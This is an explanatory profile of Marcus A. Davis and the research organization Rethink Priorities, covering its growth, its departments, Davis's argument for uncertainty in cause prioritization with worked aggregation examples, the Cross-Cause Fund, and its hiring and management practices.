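# Marcus A. Davis on Building Rethink Priorities as a Multi-Cause Research Organization

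## What is Rethink Priorities, and how did it grow?

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a nonprofit research organization that Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded in 2018. Its staff advise foundations, charities and policymakers on where money and effort would do the most good. Their subjects are unusually varied, ranging from farmed shrimp and reproductive health in West Africa to nuclear war and the possibility of conscious computers. RP's introduction to itself, *A think-and-do tank*, uses the organization's preferred label as its title. The "do" refers to the new projects RP helps start and, since May 2026, a fund through which it distributes donations. Davis has been sole chief executive since July 2024.

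RP belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. They group problems into broad cause areas, such as global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Many hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. RP once used "longtermism" as the name for its work on AI, nuclear risk and forecasting. Donors who share EA's aim have to decide whether their next dollar should go to vaccines, hen welfare or preventing a war. Making such comparisons is called cross-cause prioritization, and RP is one of the few organizations that work on it.

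### Davis before 2018

Davis grew up on the south side of Chicago, in a run-down two-flat across the street from an eight-bedroom mansion. In his mid-twenties he realized that even there, his family's income had been somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentile globally. In *Marcus Davis*, a short profile on the movement's website, he recalls spending much of his early twenties among biologists, philosophers and physicists who loved to debate how the world works but very rarely asked whether to do something about it. Then he read Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*, which describes GiveWell, an organization that evaluates global health charities by how many people they help per dollar. He decided he should obviously work on this.

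Davis started as a volunteer. In the summer of 2015 he interned at Charity Science, a small organization where he could try many kinds of work, and the internship turned into a job helping to start Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people launch new nonprofits. He then worked on Charity Science Health. Across these two ventures he analyzed interventions against global poverty, helped manage partnerships and did some of the technical work. One charity incubated by Charity Entrepreneurship later merged with another to become Suvita, which by Davis's account has sent parents 40 million text-message reminders about vaccinations.

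Davis described his next step in *Q&A with Marcus Davis*, a session at the online conference EAGxVirtual in 2020. At Charity Science, he and others had noticed many important open questions about which cause to focus on and how to make progress within a cause. An organization that tried to answer them began to appeal to him. Before committing, he built a big spreadsheet of plausible careers, with estimates of what he would earn and how much good he would do in each. It also covered counterfactuals, such as what an organization would do if it did not hire him, and where the money would go if he took a well-paid job in order to donate the salary.

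Founding an organization came out ahead in the spreadsheet. Davis gave no figures from it in the talk, and he limited the result to someone with his background and, in some areas, his lack of skills. He had no training in biology or biochemistry, and he thought a person who did might be better off working in one of those fields. When the moderator asked whether more effective altruists should start organizations, he said he had no especially strong opinion in the abstract.

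His co-founder, then known as Peter Hurford, had a day job in machine learning. Rethink Charity, another organization in the movement, incubated the new venture. At first the two men mainly wanted to find out whether they could produce anything useful, so they chose topics that seemed important to them, without a client. Davis later recalled that their joke explanation for taking on a project was that "someone really should have done this already." Their first project concerned vaccines. When the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) later created a post in global health research and development, one of its staff, Jacob Trefethen, said publicly that the foundation had cited RP's vaccine work in considering the move.

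### Three questions and a count of shrimp

Davis gave his fullest account of RP's purpose in its early years in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In *I'm interviewing Marcus Davis, co-founder of Rethink Priorities*, Wiblin (2022) asked readers on 22 August 2022 for questions to put to Davis "this week", so the interview was recorded in late August. The episode came out some months later, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt.

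Davis told Wiblin that RP tries to answer three questions: who matters morally, how we can best help them counterfactually, and how we can get better at helping them. The first covers humans, including those not yet born, and animals. In the second, as in the career spreadsheet, "counterfactually" means that help counts only to the extent that it would not have happened anyway. The second and third questions can become very narrow in practice. For example, a foundation may have a fixed number of millions to spend within its own framework and want RP to find one good intervention.

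A more basic question behind all three is how many individuals a problem affects. Davis said that before RP, the largest figure people usually cited for farmed animals was about 70 billion chickens slaughtered a year. Daniela Waldhorn, an RP researcher, set out to count shrimp. At the 2020 session, Davis said her early estimate was 240 to 320 billion killed a year, a number he had been completely unaware of. By the 2022 interview, the estimate for farmed shrimp was 320 billion, and a second estimate, for wild-caught shrimp, was 10 to 60 trillion. Neither Waldhorn nor Davis believed her result, so each recalculated it. Davis called it the most surprising thing he had learned at RP.

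The range for wild-caught shrimp is wide. Davis's figure of 1,200 shrimp a year for every person on Earth uses the low end, and the high end would give about 7,500. The figure for farmed shrimp is firmer, and more than four of them die for every farmed chicken. On deaths alone, chickens remain the larger problem only if a shrimp matters less than about a fifth as much as a chicken.

It may well matter less than that, because whether shrimp are sentient and how intensely they feel anything are open questions that can't be answered by the count. RP studies these questions as part of its research on moral weight, which is how much one species' welfare counts relative to another's. That research began with a project on invertebrate sentience that no one had commissioned. Davis says that months of examining the evidence moved him toward thinking it plausible that a wide range of these species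 are sentient. He put the probability for snails at something like 5 percent, and argued that even this was too high to justify boiling them alive. By 2022 the follow-up project had drawn on 18 people from fields such as entomology and veterinary science, and was reviewing the evidence on more than 90 capacities across a range of species.

In 2020, Davis still counted the shrimp work among RP's less plausible bets. Two years later, Wiblin pointed to the Shrimp Welfare Project, which had come out of Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation program. He suggested that founders in the program had used RP's research, and Davis agreed.

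### From two people to more than sixty

At the 2020 session, Davis said RP had 10 staff. He described it as "primarily focused on non-human animals", with some longtermist work, mainly a study of nuclear weapons that Luisa Rodriguez led in 2019. RP also ran the EA Survey, an annual questionnaire on the movement and its members, which it had taken over from Rethink Charity. Davis said he wanted RP to grow, and that it had more worthwhile projects than people to carry them out.

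RP grew quickly. In August 2022 Davis told 80,000 Hours that it had 46 permanent staff and 12 fellows, with a few more hires yet to start. One hiring round earlier that year had brought in 25 people, including fellows, or more than two-fifths of that total. He guessed that RP was among the four largest research organizations in effective altruism. By then it had four programs, and its founders had become co-CEOs. Davis oversaw animal welfare and global health, while Wildeford oversaw longtermism and surveys.

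Those numbers date from the last months before FTX collapsed. By the time the interview appeared, RP's leaders had published a statement on how the bankruptcy might affect the organization's finances and its ability to keep growing. On 17 July 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024) announced that Davis was now sole CEO of an organization with more than 60 staff around the world. Growth had slowed by then, with permanent staff increasing by roughly a third over two years after more than quadrupling between 2020 and 2022.

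Wildeford stayed on to work on AI, both at RP and as Chief Advisory Executive of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that had developed within RP. In its announcement, RP attributed the change to discussions about its future growth, to Wildeford's expertise and interests, and to developments in AI. Nothing in the announcement suggests a quarrel, and Davis had told Wiblin two years earlier that the founders had no strong ideological disagreement about the work. Wildeford later became Chief Strategy Officer at IAPS, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*.

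RP has not published a more recent total. In April 2026 its website listed 43 staff by name, compared with 60 in 2024. The 2026 list shows no AI policy staff apart from Wildeford, and IAPS was due to become a fully separate entity that year. If the 2024 figure included IAPS staff, their absence from the 2026 list would account for much of the gap. At least one of the remaining departments was expanding, as the global health team hired three researchers in 2025.

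### The departments in 2026

RP's Global Health and Development team works mostly as a research consultancy for large foundations, according to *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, 2025). It completed 12 commissioned projects in 2025, including a model for the Gates Foundation of the health and economic benefits of educating adolescent girls and young women in poorer countries. The team spends only 5 to 10 percent of its time on research it chooses itself, and wanted to raise that to 20 percent in 2026. In an August 2026 update, Rethink Priorities advertised for a new director of the team.

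The Animal Welfare department does research for advocates, funders and policymakers, particularly on fish, shrimp, farmed insects and wild animals, which few others study. If no organization exists to act on a finding, the department may help set one up. It also helps organizations coordinate. According to the August 2026 update, RP brought together five organizations with wild animal welfare programs, including its own department. They estimated that they could jointly use between $3.16 million and $8.23 million in additional funding in 2027.

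The Surveys and Data Analysis team designs and runs polls and experiments for organizations that cannot do so themselves, whatever their cause area. A charity might want to know, for instance, how the public would respond to a particular message. Most of this work is privately commissioned, so outsiders see little of it. The team also helps many smaller groups for free.

The most philosophical department is Worldview Investigations, which pairs philosophers with quantitative modelers. In RP's models, a worldview is a set of moral and empirical commitments and an attitude to risk, and the team works out how the best use of money differs between worldviews. In 2025 the team also built a model that combines rival theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally, and estimated how many digital minds could exist by 2050.

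A newer group, the Interdisciplinary Research Team, draws on existing staff to give the other departments extra capacity when they need it. According to Rethink Priorities, most of the people who run the Cross-Cause Fund come from this team and from Worldview Investigations. Rethink Priorities launched the fund on 20 May 2026 to pool donations and divide them among other giving funds in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The fund allocated more than $700,000 in its first round, Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund*.

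AI Strategy is the least developed department. RP planned to launch it in 2026 and, at the start of that year, was looking for someone to lead it. According to the job advertisement, Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead*, the team's task is to find neglected ways to reduce existential risk from transformative AI and to help new projects in that field start. Nobody on the April 2026 staff list has an AI strategy title.

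Special Projects provides fiscal sponsorship and does no research. The sponsorship lets a young project operate under RP's legal and tax-exempt status before it has its own, and Special Projects handles the project's accounts, recruitment and other administration. The projects pay fees that cover the cost. Most of those it supported in 2025 work on AI, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Truthful AI, whose director Owain Evans says the sponsorship let the group hire quickly and let him maintain his visa.

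## Why does Davis want one organization to cover several causes?

Davis has defended RP's breadth in two ways. In 2020 and 2022 he made the practical argument that researchers do the most good on important questions that hardly anyone else is studying, and that those questions are scattered across causes. In July 2025 he made the philosophical argument that the evidence for putting any one cause above all the others is too weak to justify much confidence. A person could accept either argument without the other, and both would need further steps to justify a single organization with departments for animals, health and AI.

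### Questions that few people study

The practical argument rests on diminishing returns. In *Q&A with Marcus Davis*, he said most of RP's early work concerned animals because few organizations did research in that field compared with global health or even longtermism. Open Philanthropy had only three people working on animals full-time. He thought extra researchers in the field had a strong chance of achieving a lot. For the same reason, RP left evaluating global poverty charities to GiveWell. The founders also chose topics that suited their skills. Both liked quantitative work, so within longtermism they chose nuclear weapons, where they had data to model, over the more speculative risks from AI.

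By 2022 Davis was tying the argument to money, telling 80,000 Hours that spending on global health and on longtermism might each reach hundreds of millions of dollars, so it was important to answer basic questions about both. This was the serious point behind his joke that someone should have done the work already. Besides the shrimp count, RP had looked at how to control rats without poisons that make them bleed internally for hours or days, and at whether noise from offshore oil exploration harms sea animals.

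The noise project also shows a limit of the argument. When Wiblin marveled that nobody would think to ask about this, Davis replied that environmentalists had cared about it for a while. RP's contribution was to study it in terms of the animals' welfare. Whether a question counts as neglected therefore depends partly on what the person asking it values, and someone certain that only the long-run future matters would not care how few people study rat poison.

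The practical argument also supports covering several causes only while the neglected questions are spread across them. If a field fills up with researchers, the same reasoning implies that RP should leave it. And several small, separate groups could answer such questions just as well as one large one.

### Why Davis distrusts confident rankings

Davis (2025) makes the philosophical argument in the essay *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, starting with comparisons that need little philosophy. Saving 100 lives is better than saving 10, and it is also better than giving 100 people an hour of art for the same money. Choosing between malaria nets and pandemic prevention is harder because it depends on which ethical theory is right, how to act when the odds are very long, and population ethics, which deals with the value of creating people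 or preventing their existence. Anyone who confidently ranks one cause first has taken a position on all of these, whether they realize it or not.

His next premise is that the evidence for any such position is weak. For example, expected value reasoning, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, can lead to fanaticism, where a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a certain good. People who agree that the theory implies this can still disagree about whether it is a tolerable flaw in a tidy theory or a reason to reject it. Davis finds the same pattern in a 2013 thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who tested five views of population ethics against twelve cases and found that every view had trouble with some of them. Beckstead favored the view that fared best, but Davis finds it hard to believe that anyone could be 90 percent sure on evidence of this kind.

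Davis then asks readers to imagine that biologists have ten theories of how life began. They have disagreed for decades, including about which methods to use and what each method shows, and decisive evidence is unlikely ever to arrive. They also have social and financial reasons to stick with the theory they first defended. Davis thinks an outsider's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in any one theory should be not much higher than 0.1 and definitely not above 0.5. Even a biologist in the field could hardly justify much more than 0.2, though many might profess 0.75 or higher. He thinks enough of the questions behind cause prioritization resemble this one.

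The 0.1 figure comes from having ten rival theories, but ethics may have fewer serious ones. In Clearer Thinking's *What beats intuition when it comes to doing good?* (2026), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Davis guessed that philosophers split roughly evenly between three families of theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by character. An even split would put each at about a third, still far from 0.75. A bigger gap in the analogy is that rival theories can recommend the same action. If all ten theories of ethics favored malaria nets, a donor could buy nets and ignore the dispute. Davis therefore needs to show that the disagreement affects decisions.

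### How the same beliefs can favor different causes

Someone who is unsure which theory is right can still decide by using an aggregation method, a rule for turning several worldviews, each held with some confidence, into one choice. Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament tool for this purpose, in which parties represent worldviews and are sized by the user's confidence in them. For his essay, Davis entered nine hypothetical projects, three each from global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. He then tried several ways of dividing confidence among theories, such as equally among all of them or only among consequentialist ones. When he kept that division the same, changing the aggregation method could send 75 percent or more of the money to any of the three causes, and in some cases nearly all of it.

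An invented example shows how this can happen. The credences below match a set that Davis mentioned to Greenberg, but the scores are made up. They represent how much good a dollar does in each cause according to worldviews A, B and C.

| Worldview | Credence | Catastrophic risk | Animals | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

- **Weighted average.** Multiply each score by the credence and add up the results. Catastrophic risk gets 5, animals get 1 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 3.25, and health gets 2.25. All the money goes to catastrophic risk.
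- **Ranking points.** Ignore the size of the scores. A cause earns two points for coming first in a worldview, one for second and none for last, and these points are multiplied by the credence. Animals win with 1.25, against 1 for catastrophic risk and 0.75 for health, because they never come last.
- **Proportional split.** Give each worldview a share of the budget equal to its credence, and spend that share on its top cause. Catastrophic risk gets half the money, and animals and health get a quarter each.

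Davis told Clearer Thinking that he is "pretty sympathetic" to the proportional split, though not certain that it is right.

In his essay, Davis also tried adding a tenth project, on reducing the worst pest management practices. With consequentialist theories only, this substantially changed the result of the ranking method, known as the Borda count, but made only a marginal difference to the results of the other methods. The same can happen in the invented example. Suppose a second catastrophic-risk project scores 5 under A and −1 under B and C. With four options, first place now earns three points. The original catastrophic-risk project gets 2, animals 1.75, health 1.25 and the new project 1. Catastrophic risk moves ahead of animals, even though the scores of the original three causes haven't changed and the new project finished last. The weighted average and the proportional split give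 the same answers as before. Sensitivity to added options is a well-known weakness of the Borda count, so Davis's tenth project is at least as good a reason to distrust that method as to distrust rankings of causes in general.

A donor could respond by choosing one method and sticking to it. The prominent candidate within EA is maximizing expected choiceworthiness, a form of weighted average. Davis replies that even this method leaves too much open, because ethical theories do not share a scale. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose rescaling the theories so that the scores of each have the same variance. Applied to the table, with scores measured from each worldview's average, this puts animals first at about 0.11, ahead of catastrophic risk at 0.05 and health at −0.17. A donor who had settled on a weighted average would still have to decide whether to rescale, and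 in this case that decision would determine which cause ranks first.

Weighted averages are also sensitive to theories that exaggerate the stakes. Suppose a donor gives a theory 10 percent credence, and gives 0.1 percent to a version that makes the same recommendations but multiplies all the stakes by 100,000. The exaggerated version counts 1,000 times as much as the ordinary one in the weighted average. Such versions may dominate the decision unless the donor can nearly rule them out.

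The last premise is that nobody has strong evidence for any particular method. Philosophers have worked seriously on the problem only since about 2000. Davis argues that a compelling philosophical argument for one method is weaker evidence than a single randomized trial, which effective altruists already hesitate to rely on. The comparison is hard to check because trials and arguments are used to answer such different questions, but the field's youth is a good reason for caution. He concludes that nobody should be confident that any one cause is best, whether it is preventing catastrophes, reducing animal suffering or helping people in extreme poverty.

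### Can intuition or anti-realism settle the matter?

Davis thinks that relying on intuition or common sense when the arguments are this weak makes things worse, because one person's intuition on these questions is weaker evidence than a single study. It is common sense that extinction would be terrible and that torturing animals is wrong, but a donor can't work out from that how to divide a budget between the two problems.

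On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg raised a more practical worry, that people trust a number too much because it came out of a spreadsheet. He said he tends to throw away a whole model when he finds an assumption he disagrees with, and would rather go back and forth between model and intuition until the two agree. Davis accepted much of this, including that single best guesses can mislead and that people should be skeptical of a complicated model nobody has checked. But he asked why intuition would do better if an elaborate model can't capture everything that matters. With an explicit model, a critic can at least find the disputed assumption, change it and see whether the answer is different.

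Davis trusts his intuition about whether he will like a film because he has seen so many, but nobody has that kind of practice at combining moral theories. He built a spreadsheet to choose a family car, but not to decide whether to have a child. His defense of models is persuasive but limited, since their credences and moral weights still rest partly on intuition. A model's advantage is that other people can see these inputs.

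Another objection is that if philosophy can't tell us which cause is best, then anything goes, and a donor can't tell a good charity from a scam. Davis answers this in *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy*, a shorter version of the essay, by comparing two charities that provide malaria nets. He considers the Against Malaria Foundation better at saving lives than United to Beat Malaria, and donors don't need a view about animals or the far future to see that. Only the choice among the strongest candidates from different causes remains open, and there he advises donors to "accept mystery". This answers the objection well, but it also means that donors can make many useful comparisons within a single cause, where a specialist organization could help them just as well.

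Moral anti-realists believe there are no moral facts independent of what people value, so some of them may see nothing to be uncertain about. Davis admits that his argument can't persuade someone who is willing to ignore all evidence. But a person who cares only about what happens within a mile of home could use the same defense, and many anti-realists aren't willing to ignore all evidence.

After reading the essay, one such anti-realist argued to Davis that someone who has reflected carefully can reasonably form a conviction on a disputed question, such as whether it is morally important to create happy people. Davis replied that people with different convictions would still have to bargain, so the practical result might be much the same. He said he was "not super confident" that the reader was wrong, and pointed out that they were trading analogies without decisive evidence, which he had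 complained about in the essay. The reader's objection weakens Davis's argument when applied to an individual with settled values, but it matters less for an organization whose many clients have settled on different ones.

### From spreading donations to a multi-cause organization

Davis takes his uncertainty as a reason to diversify, but writes that a full justification is beyond the scope of the essay. The gap is wider for an organization than for a donor. Someone who accepted every premise could give a third of their money to each of three specialist funds and never need RP. The case for a multi-cause organization requires at least three more premises:

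1. Comparing causes explicitly leads to better decisions than simply dividing the money.
2. A good comparison requires detailed knowledge of each cause.
3. That knowledge is easier to use when the experts share an employer than when a small team consults outside specialists.

Rethink Priorities says that understanding trade-offs and connections between areas is important for long-term impact, but Davis applies this mainly to large donors. He told Greenberg that someone giving away $1,000 can mostly ignore the problem of aggregation, while a foundation spending millions should take it seriously.

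The Cross-Cause Fund puts all three premises into practice and lets small donors leave the problem to RP. In the fund's launch announcement, RP estimated that only 2 percent of EA's prioritization resources in 2025 went to comparing specific interventions across causes. The rest went to dividing money among causes by rough rules and then looking for the best projects within each. RP objects to this two-step process because projects within a cause differ enormously, so a donor's general impression of the cause can obscure the merits of a particular project.

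The fund's model covers eight giving funds. RP's researchers estimate what each achieves in the units of its own field, such as years of human life saved or years of animal suffering avoided, and convert everything into years of human life. They do this under 14 worldviews, which differ in moral weights, attitude to risk and the value given to the distant future. They then use each of nine aggregation methods to distribute an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more money, and average the nine results, weighting each by their confidence in the method. This reflects Davis's uncertainty about methods, but the final averaging is itself an aggregation method that RP had to choose.

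A commenter on the Rethink Priorities announcement said that 46 percent of the money was to go to animal welfare at launch. Another commenter, Nick Laing, put the EA Animal Welfare Fund's share at 13 percent. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the split, because that part depends on very uncertain estimates of how likely each danger is to destroy humanity.

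The fund provides some evidence that it helps to employ experts on several causes in one organization. RP's global health researchers gave feedback on the model's assumptions, and Davis told Laing that being able to consult them was a benefit of employing teams across causes. He also thought RP's earlier research on lead poisoning had helped it model a fund that works on lead. But RP got much of its information from published estimates, fund managers and outside experts, and it relies on the recipient funds to vet individual projects. In-house expertise clearly helped, but a small team with good outside advisers might have done as well.

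Laing's main concern was bias. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests, and concluded that half of them had been strong advocates for animal welfare work while none had a special interest in global health. Davis answered that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors, and that the project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started her EA career in global health. He added that he considered no EA organization unbiased on this question, including RP, and that RP published its assumptions for this reason. He wrote that RP works across all these areas "because I, personally, think it's a good idea". He also wished that other groups would build similar models so that people could compare them. That wish fits his essay, since anyone who doubts every method of combining worldviews should be reluctant to depend on one organization's model.

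### The discount for AI

The commenter who cited the 46 percent figure also doubted that so much should go to animal welfare, since AI might change the world so radically that the work of today's charities no longer matters. The model includes a discount for this. RP's announcement defined the discount as reflecting the chance that AI takes an extreme action that reduces the impact of other work. Davis described it more broadly, as a 40 percent cut that also covers less extreme ways AI might make current work less effective. He arrived at 40 percent by informally asking several people who work on AI or cause prioritization, including some at AI labs, and adding his own judgment. He called it an approximation with no rigorous model behind it.

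Davis said the exact figure made little difference. Raising the discount to 90 percent would cut the score of every project outside AI safety to a sixth of its previous value, yet AI safety would receive only slightly more money. Catastrophic risks as a whole would receive less, probably because the discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. He attributed the small effect to the interaction of risk attitudes, diminishing returns and the way the model combines worldviews.

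The invented example shows how the last of these can work. If the catastrophic-risk column stands for AI safety and the scores for animals and health are cut by 90 percent, animals drop from 6 to 0.6 under worldview B, but AI safety still scores 0. The order of the causes stays the same in every worldview, so the ranking method and the proportional split give the same results as before.

The stability therefore depends partly on how much credence RP gives to worldviews in which AI safety work has little value. Laura Duffy, an RP researcher, said in the same discussion that five of the 14 worldviews exclude all effects more than 100 years away, and that these five together receive 30 percent of the credence. A critic who wants more money for AI safety would probably achieve more by challenging those credences than by arguing for a larger discount.

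Davis agreed that the discount was crude. He said future versions might use different figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons, because both interact with AI. He also wanted to distinguish AI making a project less effective from AI making it less likely to have any effect, and to account for when each might happen. He suggested setting the numbers through a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's answers.

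## How does Davis organize, hire and manage across causes?

RP employs experts on several causes, but they mostly work separately. Davis told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that the animal welfare and longtermism departments did not need to talk to each other much day to day. The departments shared leaders and operations staff, and he wanted them to learn from each other how to hire and manage people.

### How the founders divided the work

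For a time, Davis ran animal welfare and global health while Wildeford ran longtermism and surveys, a split Davis called "one of convenience". The founders had to divide a growing organization somehow, and Wildeford's earlier job in machine learning suited him to longtermism. RP also did a lot of work for Open Philanthropy, which had divided itself along similar lines. Davis found it easier to look after one or two relationships there than to keep checking with Wildeford who had spoken to whom. The projects within each half also had more in common with one another and needed similar kinds of researchers.

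Some subjects could have gone to either founder. Climate change, for example, affects both poor people today and the long-run future, so they considered how RP's stakeholders classified the work and how likely climate change was to cause human extinction within the century. Both considerations favored putting it in the global health department. By July 2023 Davis had also taken on Worldview Investigations, while Wildeford had surveys and two AI-focused teams.

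Wildeford's account fits Davis's claim that the founders had no strong ideological disagreement. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Wildeford (2023) said the two had discussed several times whether one of them should become sole CEO, but it had never made sense. He thought Davis made RP more careful, at the risk of going too slowly, and that he himself made it more visionary, at the risk of chaos. He was unsure whether to recommend sharing the role to others, but thought it could work for co-founders who have an equal claim to the job, balance each other and can divide the work clearly.

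Their priorities differed somewhat. In the same session, Wildeford said he saw AI risk as more pressing than animal welfare at the time, a firmer ranking than Davis's later essay would encourage. But he was explaining where he would donate his own money, and said that what RP should do was a very different question. Separate portfolios probably made it easier for them to run RP together without settling which cause came first.

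### Specialists in a broad organization

Rethink Priorities had few generalist researchers in 2022. Davis usually hired people into a single cause, sometimes looking for a policy background or particular quantitative skills. The staff list that Rethink Priorities published for a question-and-answer session in November 2021 included 17 researchers outside the survey team. Only Jason Schukraft covered two causes. He was responsible for both moral weight and global health.

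Davis might use contractors for reports that require expertise too narrow for a permanent job. The moral weight project, for example, used 18 specialists, and RP would have struggled to keep an expert in each of their fields busy after the project ended.

Specialists are hard to replace, however. In 2020 RP started a series on health economics that depended almost entirely on one staff member's expertise. That person left partway through, and RP never finished the series. In their June 2023 reflection, *Five Years of Rethink Priorities*, Wildeford and Davis listed it among their unsuccessful projects. They had always tried to avoid depending on one person.

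Specialists are also difficult to move between causes. A reader asked why RP kept investing in global health when its own research made animal work look more cost-effective. Davis replied that most people who work on a cause are not neutral between causes. If RP closed its global health team, those researchers would not simply become animal researchers with influence over a comparable amount of money.

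This limits how far RP can shift its effort when its leaders change their minds about priorities. It can hire more people in one department than another, but it can't reassign a malaria expert to do an entomologist's work. Davis has said that RP's mix of causes depends partly on whom it can hire, along with funding, the research opportunities in each field and the chance of influencing anyone.

### Hiring without much regard for CVs

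For the big hiring round of early 2022, RP's staff listed people who might suit each job and sent them hundreds of individual emails and LinkedIn messages. They also advertised on social media and on job boards, including the 80,000 Hours board, which Davis called one of RP's best sources of candidates.

Applicants first answered written prompts. Those who did well usually went on to a skills test and an interview, in an order that varied between rounds. An interviewer might describe a hard research problem, ask for the candidate's thoughts, and then stop talking. Davis wanted to see how many considerations the candidate could raise on either side, and how good those considerations were. He looked for skepticism, open-mindedness and, for many roles, some statistical ability.

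Davis gave very little weight to CVs or traditional credentials, except where a job may require them, such as bar membership for a lawyer. For one animal welfare job, RP asked applicants to link to a paper that showed their statistical ability. Davis said he cared more about whether they could solve problems than about the paper's prestige.

Davis told 80,000 Hours that CVs had not been very useful for predicting which applicants would reach the later rounds of hiring. This is weak evidence against CVs, because RP chose what those rounds tested. A better check would be to compare CVs with how well hires did the job, but he mentioned no such comparison.

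Many of the people RP hired already knew something about effective altruism. Davis tried not to overvalue this, because a newcomer could catch up with three weeks of reading. He considered where candidates were at the time and where they would be in six months and in three years.

He said it had been surprisingly easy to find enough good people, partly because RP now paid reasonably well. Being fully remote also helped. In 2022 RP had staff in at least 11 countries, with no more than five or six in any one city, and many could not have moved even if RP had wanted them to. Linch Zhang, then an RP researcher, pointed out in the 2021 session that other people prefer to work in an office. Zhang thought a similar organization with a physical location might attract researchers RP could not use well.

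### From managing researchers to managing managers

Davis said that managing people did not come naturally to him but that he had adjusted smoothly. The biggest change was going from one layer of management to two. Once he was managing managers, he needed clear reporting lines and agreed practices that would reach people he no longer supervised himself.

RP had started preparing for this in 2021, when a shortage of managers was its main staffing constraint. That summer it took on enough interns to double in size for three months, partly so that its researchers could practice managing. It also offered them basic management training.

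RP limited how many people each manager supervised, though Davis did not give the number in the interview. Managers planned a new employee's role before the person arrived. The first couple of weeks went mostly to administrative setup, with extra meetings to check that the newcomer was doing all right.

The preparation seems to have worked. By June 2023, Wildeford and Davis often had more people who wanted to manage than staff for them to supervise. They thought their managers could take on another dozen people fairly easily, although many of the new managers would be quite junior.

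All this support is expensive. Wildeford estimated in 2023 that an additional researcher cost about $174,000 a year. Salary accounted for $87,000, and taxes, benefits, equipment and travel for $28,000. The remaining $59,000, about a third of the total, paid for extra operations and management. A single-cause organization would have these costs too, so the estimate does not show how much of the expense comes from covering several causes.

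### Operations staff came too late

Davis considers it a mistake that RP waited so long to hire professional operations staff. When RP had seven or eight employees, he was still preparing the budgets and running the finances himself, with some help from Rethink Charity. He made no dramatic legal mistakes, but the work left him less time to think about research. He came to see his limited attention as one of the biggest constraints on RP's growth.

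In 2020 RP hired Abraham Rowe, who had run the nonprofit Wild Animal Initiative, as director of operations. Davis said in *Q&A with Marcus Davis* that spending less time on business operations was "like gold". Rowe later became chief operating officer. He tried to hire operations staff a few months before RP expanded, while the existing team could still handle the work.

Even so, RP grew faster than the systems meant to support it. Wildeford and Davis wrote that they should have put more resources into project management before the 2022 expansion. By mid-2023 RP was short of operations capacity again. Its twice-yearly anonymous staff surveys suggested that staff were still happy overall, but somewhat less than before. RP had also added five board members and commissioned an outside review of its practices, according to a July 2023 update from Rethink Priorities.

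When someone asked in the 2021 session what explained RP's success, Davis offered what he called "rather generic advice":

- Hire very good people, train them and trust them to do their jobs.
- Ask staff what isn't working and fix it.
- Borrow good practices from organizations that have already succeeded.
- Make the organization a pleasant place to work.

He was reluctant to credit the founders with unusual skill. He had met many talented and driven people whose ventures struggled, and thought luck and timing had played a part.

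Another staff member thought other organizations could copy much of what RP did, including its habit of asking in advance what problems growth would cause. The same person had turned down other job offers partly because RP seemed unusually good at growing without lowering its standards. These employees were answering in public while RP was raising money, so it isn't surprising that they were positive.

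### What connects the departments

Davis worried about departments becoming silos, though he saw little need for them to coordinate every day. These positions are compatible if he mainly wants departments to share methods. The animal welfare team can copy a good skills test from the AI team without knowing anything about AI policy. To spread such lessons, RP held monthly meetings for all staff, separate meetings where managers exchanged stories, and regular social events. Departments had their own retreats, such as the global health team's in Frankfurt. The whole staff was due to meet in person in autumn 2022 for the first time in a couple of years.

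Meetings did not solve every coordination problem. Rowe had reported mild siloing in 2021, with some people unsure what their colleagues were working on. In 2023 departments still handled deadlines differently. Some worked to firm external dates, while others decided for themselves when more research was no longer worth the time. Some of that difference makes sense, since a client may need a report before a funding decision, while philosophical research on moral weight may have no such deadline.

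The survey and Worldview Investigations teams connect the causes more closely because their work applies to all of them. Wildeford also argued that each team has better access to money, staff and oversight within RP than it would have alone. This is plausible for a new team without its own administrators. But the independent projects that RP sponsors also use its administrators, so teams can share them without belonging to the same research organization.

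In 2022 Davis wanted unrestricted money to hire generalists who could help wherever RP needed them. RP's leaders later announced a "research hub" for 2026, the Interdisciplinary Research Team, which meets a similar need. Its first tasks included preparing RP to advise on new philanthropic money entering effective altruism and helping to evaluate RP's own work. RP said the team formalized the way departments already lent each other staff. Because the team relies on existing employees, it can help a busy department only when another has people to spare.

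### When a researcher disagrees

Departments can share a funder, so one researcher's conclusions may threaten a colleague's budget. Saulius Šimčikas, a former RP researcher, objected to how the organization had handled his article on wild animal welfare. Davis replied publicly that RP's leaders had found the article's reasoning unconvincing and declined to publish it as an RP position. He said he had encouraged Šimčikas to publish it independently, and denied that Open Philanthropy had been a factor. According to Davis, Šimčikas had said this was not why he resigned.

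Davis explained that RP's policy allows researchers to disagree with leaders and donors. But if a researcher plans to send a main funder something implying that the funder should sharply cut a department's money, the leaders want to know beforehand roughly what it will say. They sometimes want RP to present a single position to its most important donors, or to make clear that a view belongs to a minority.

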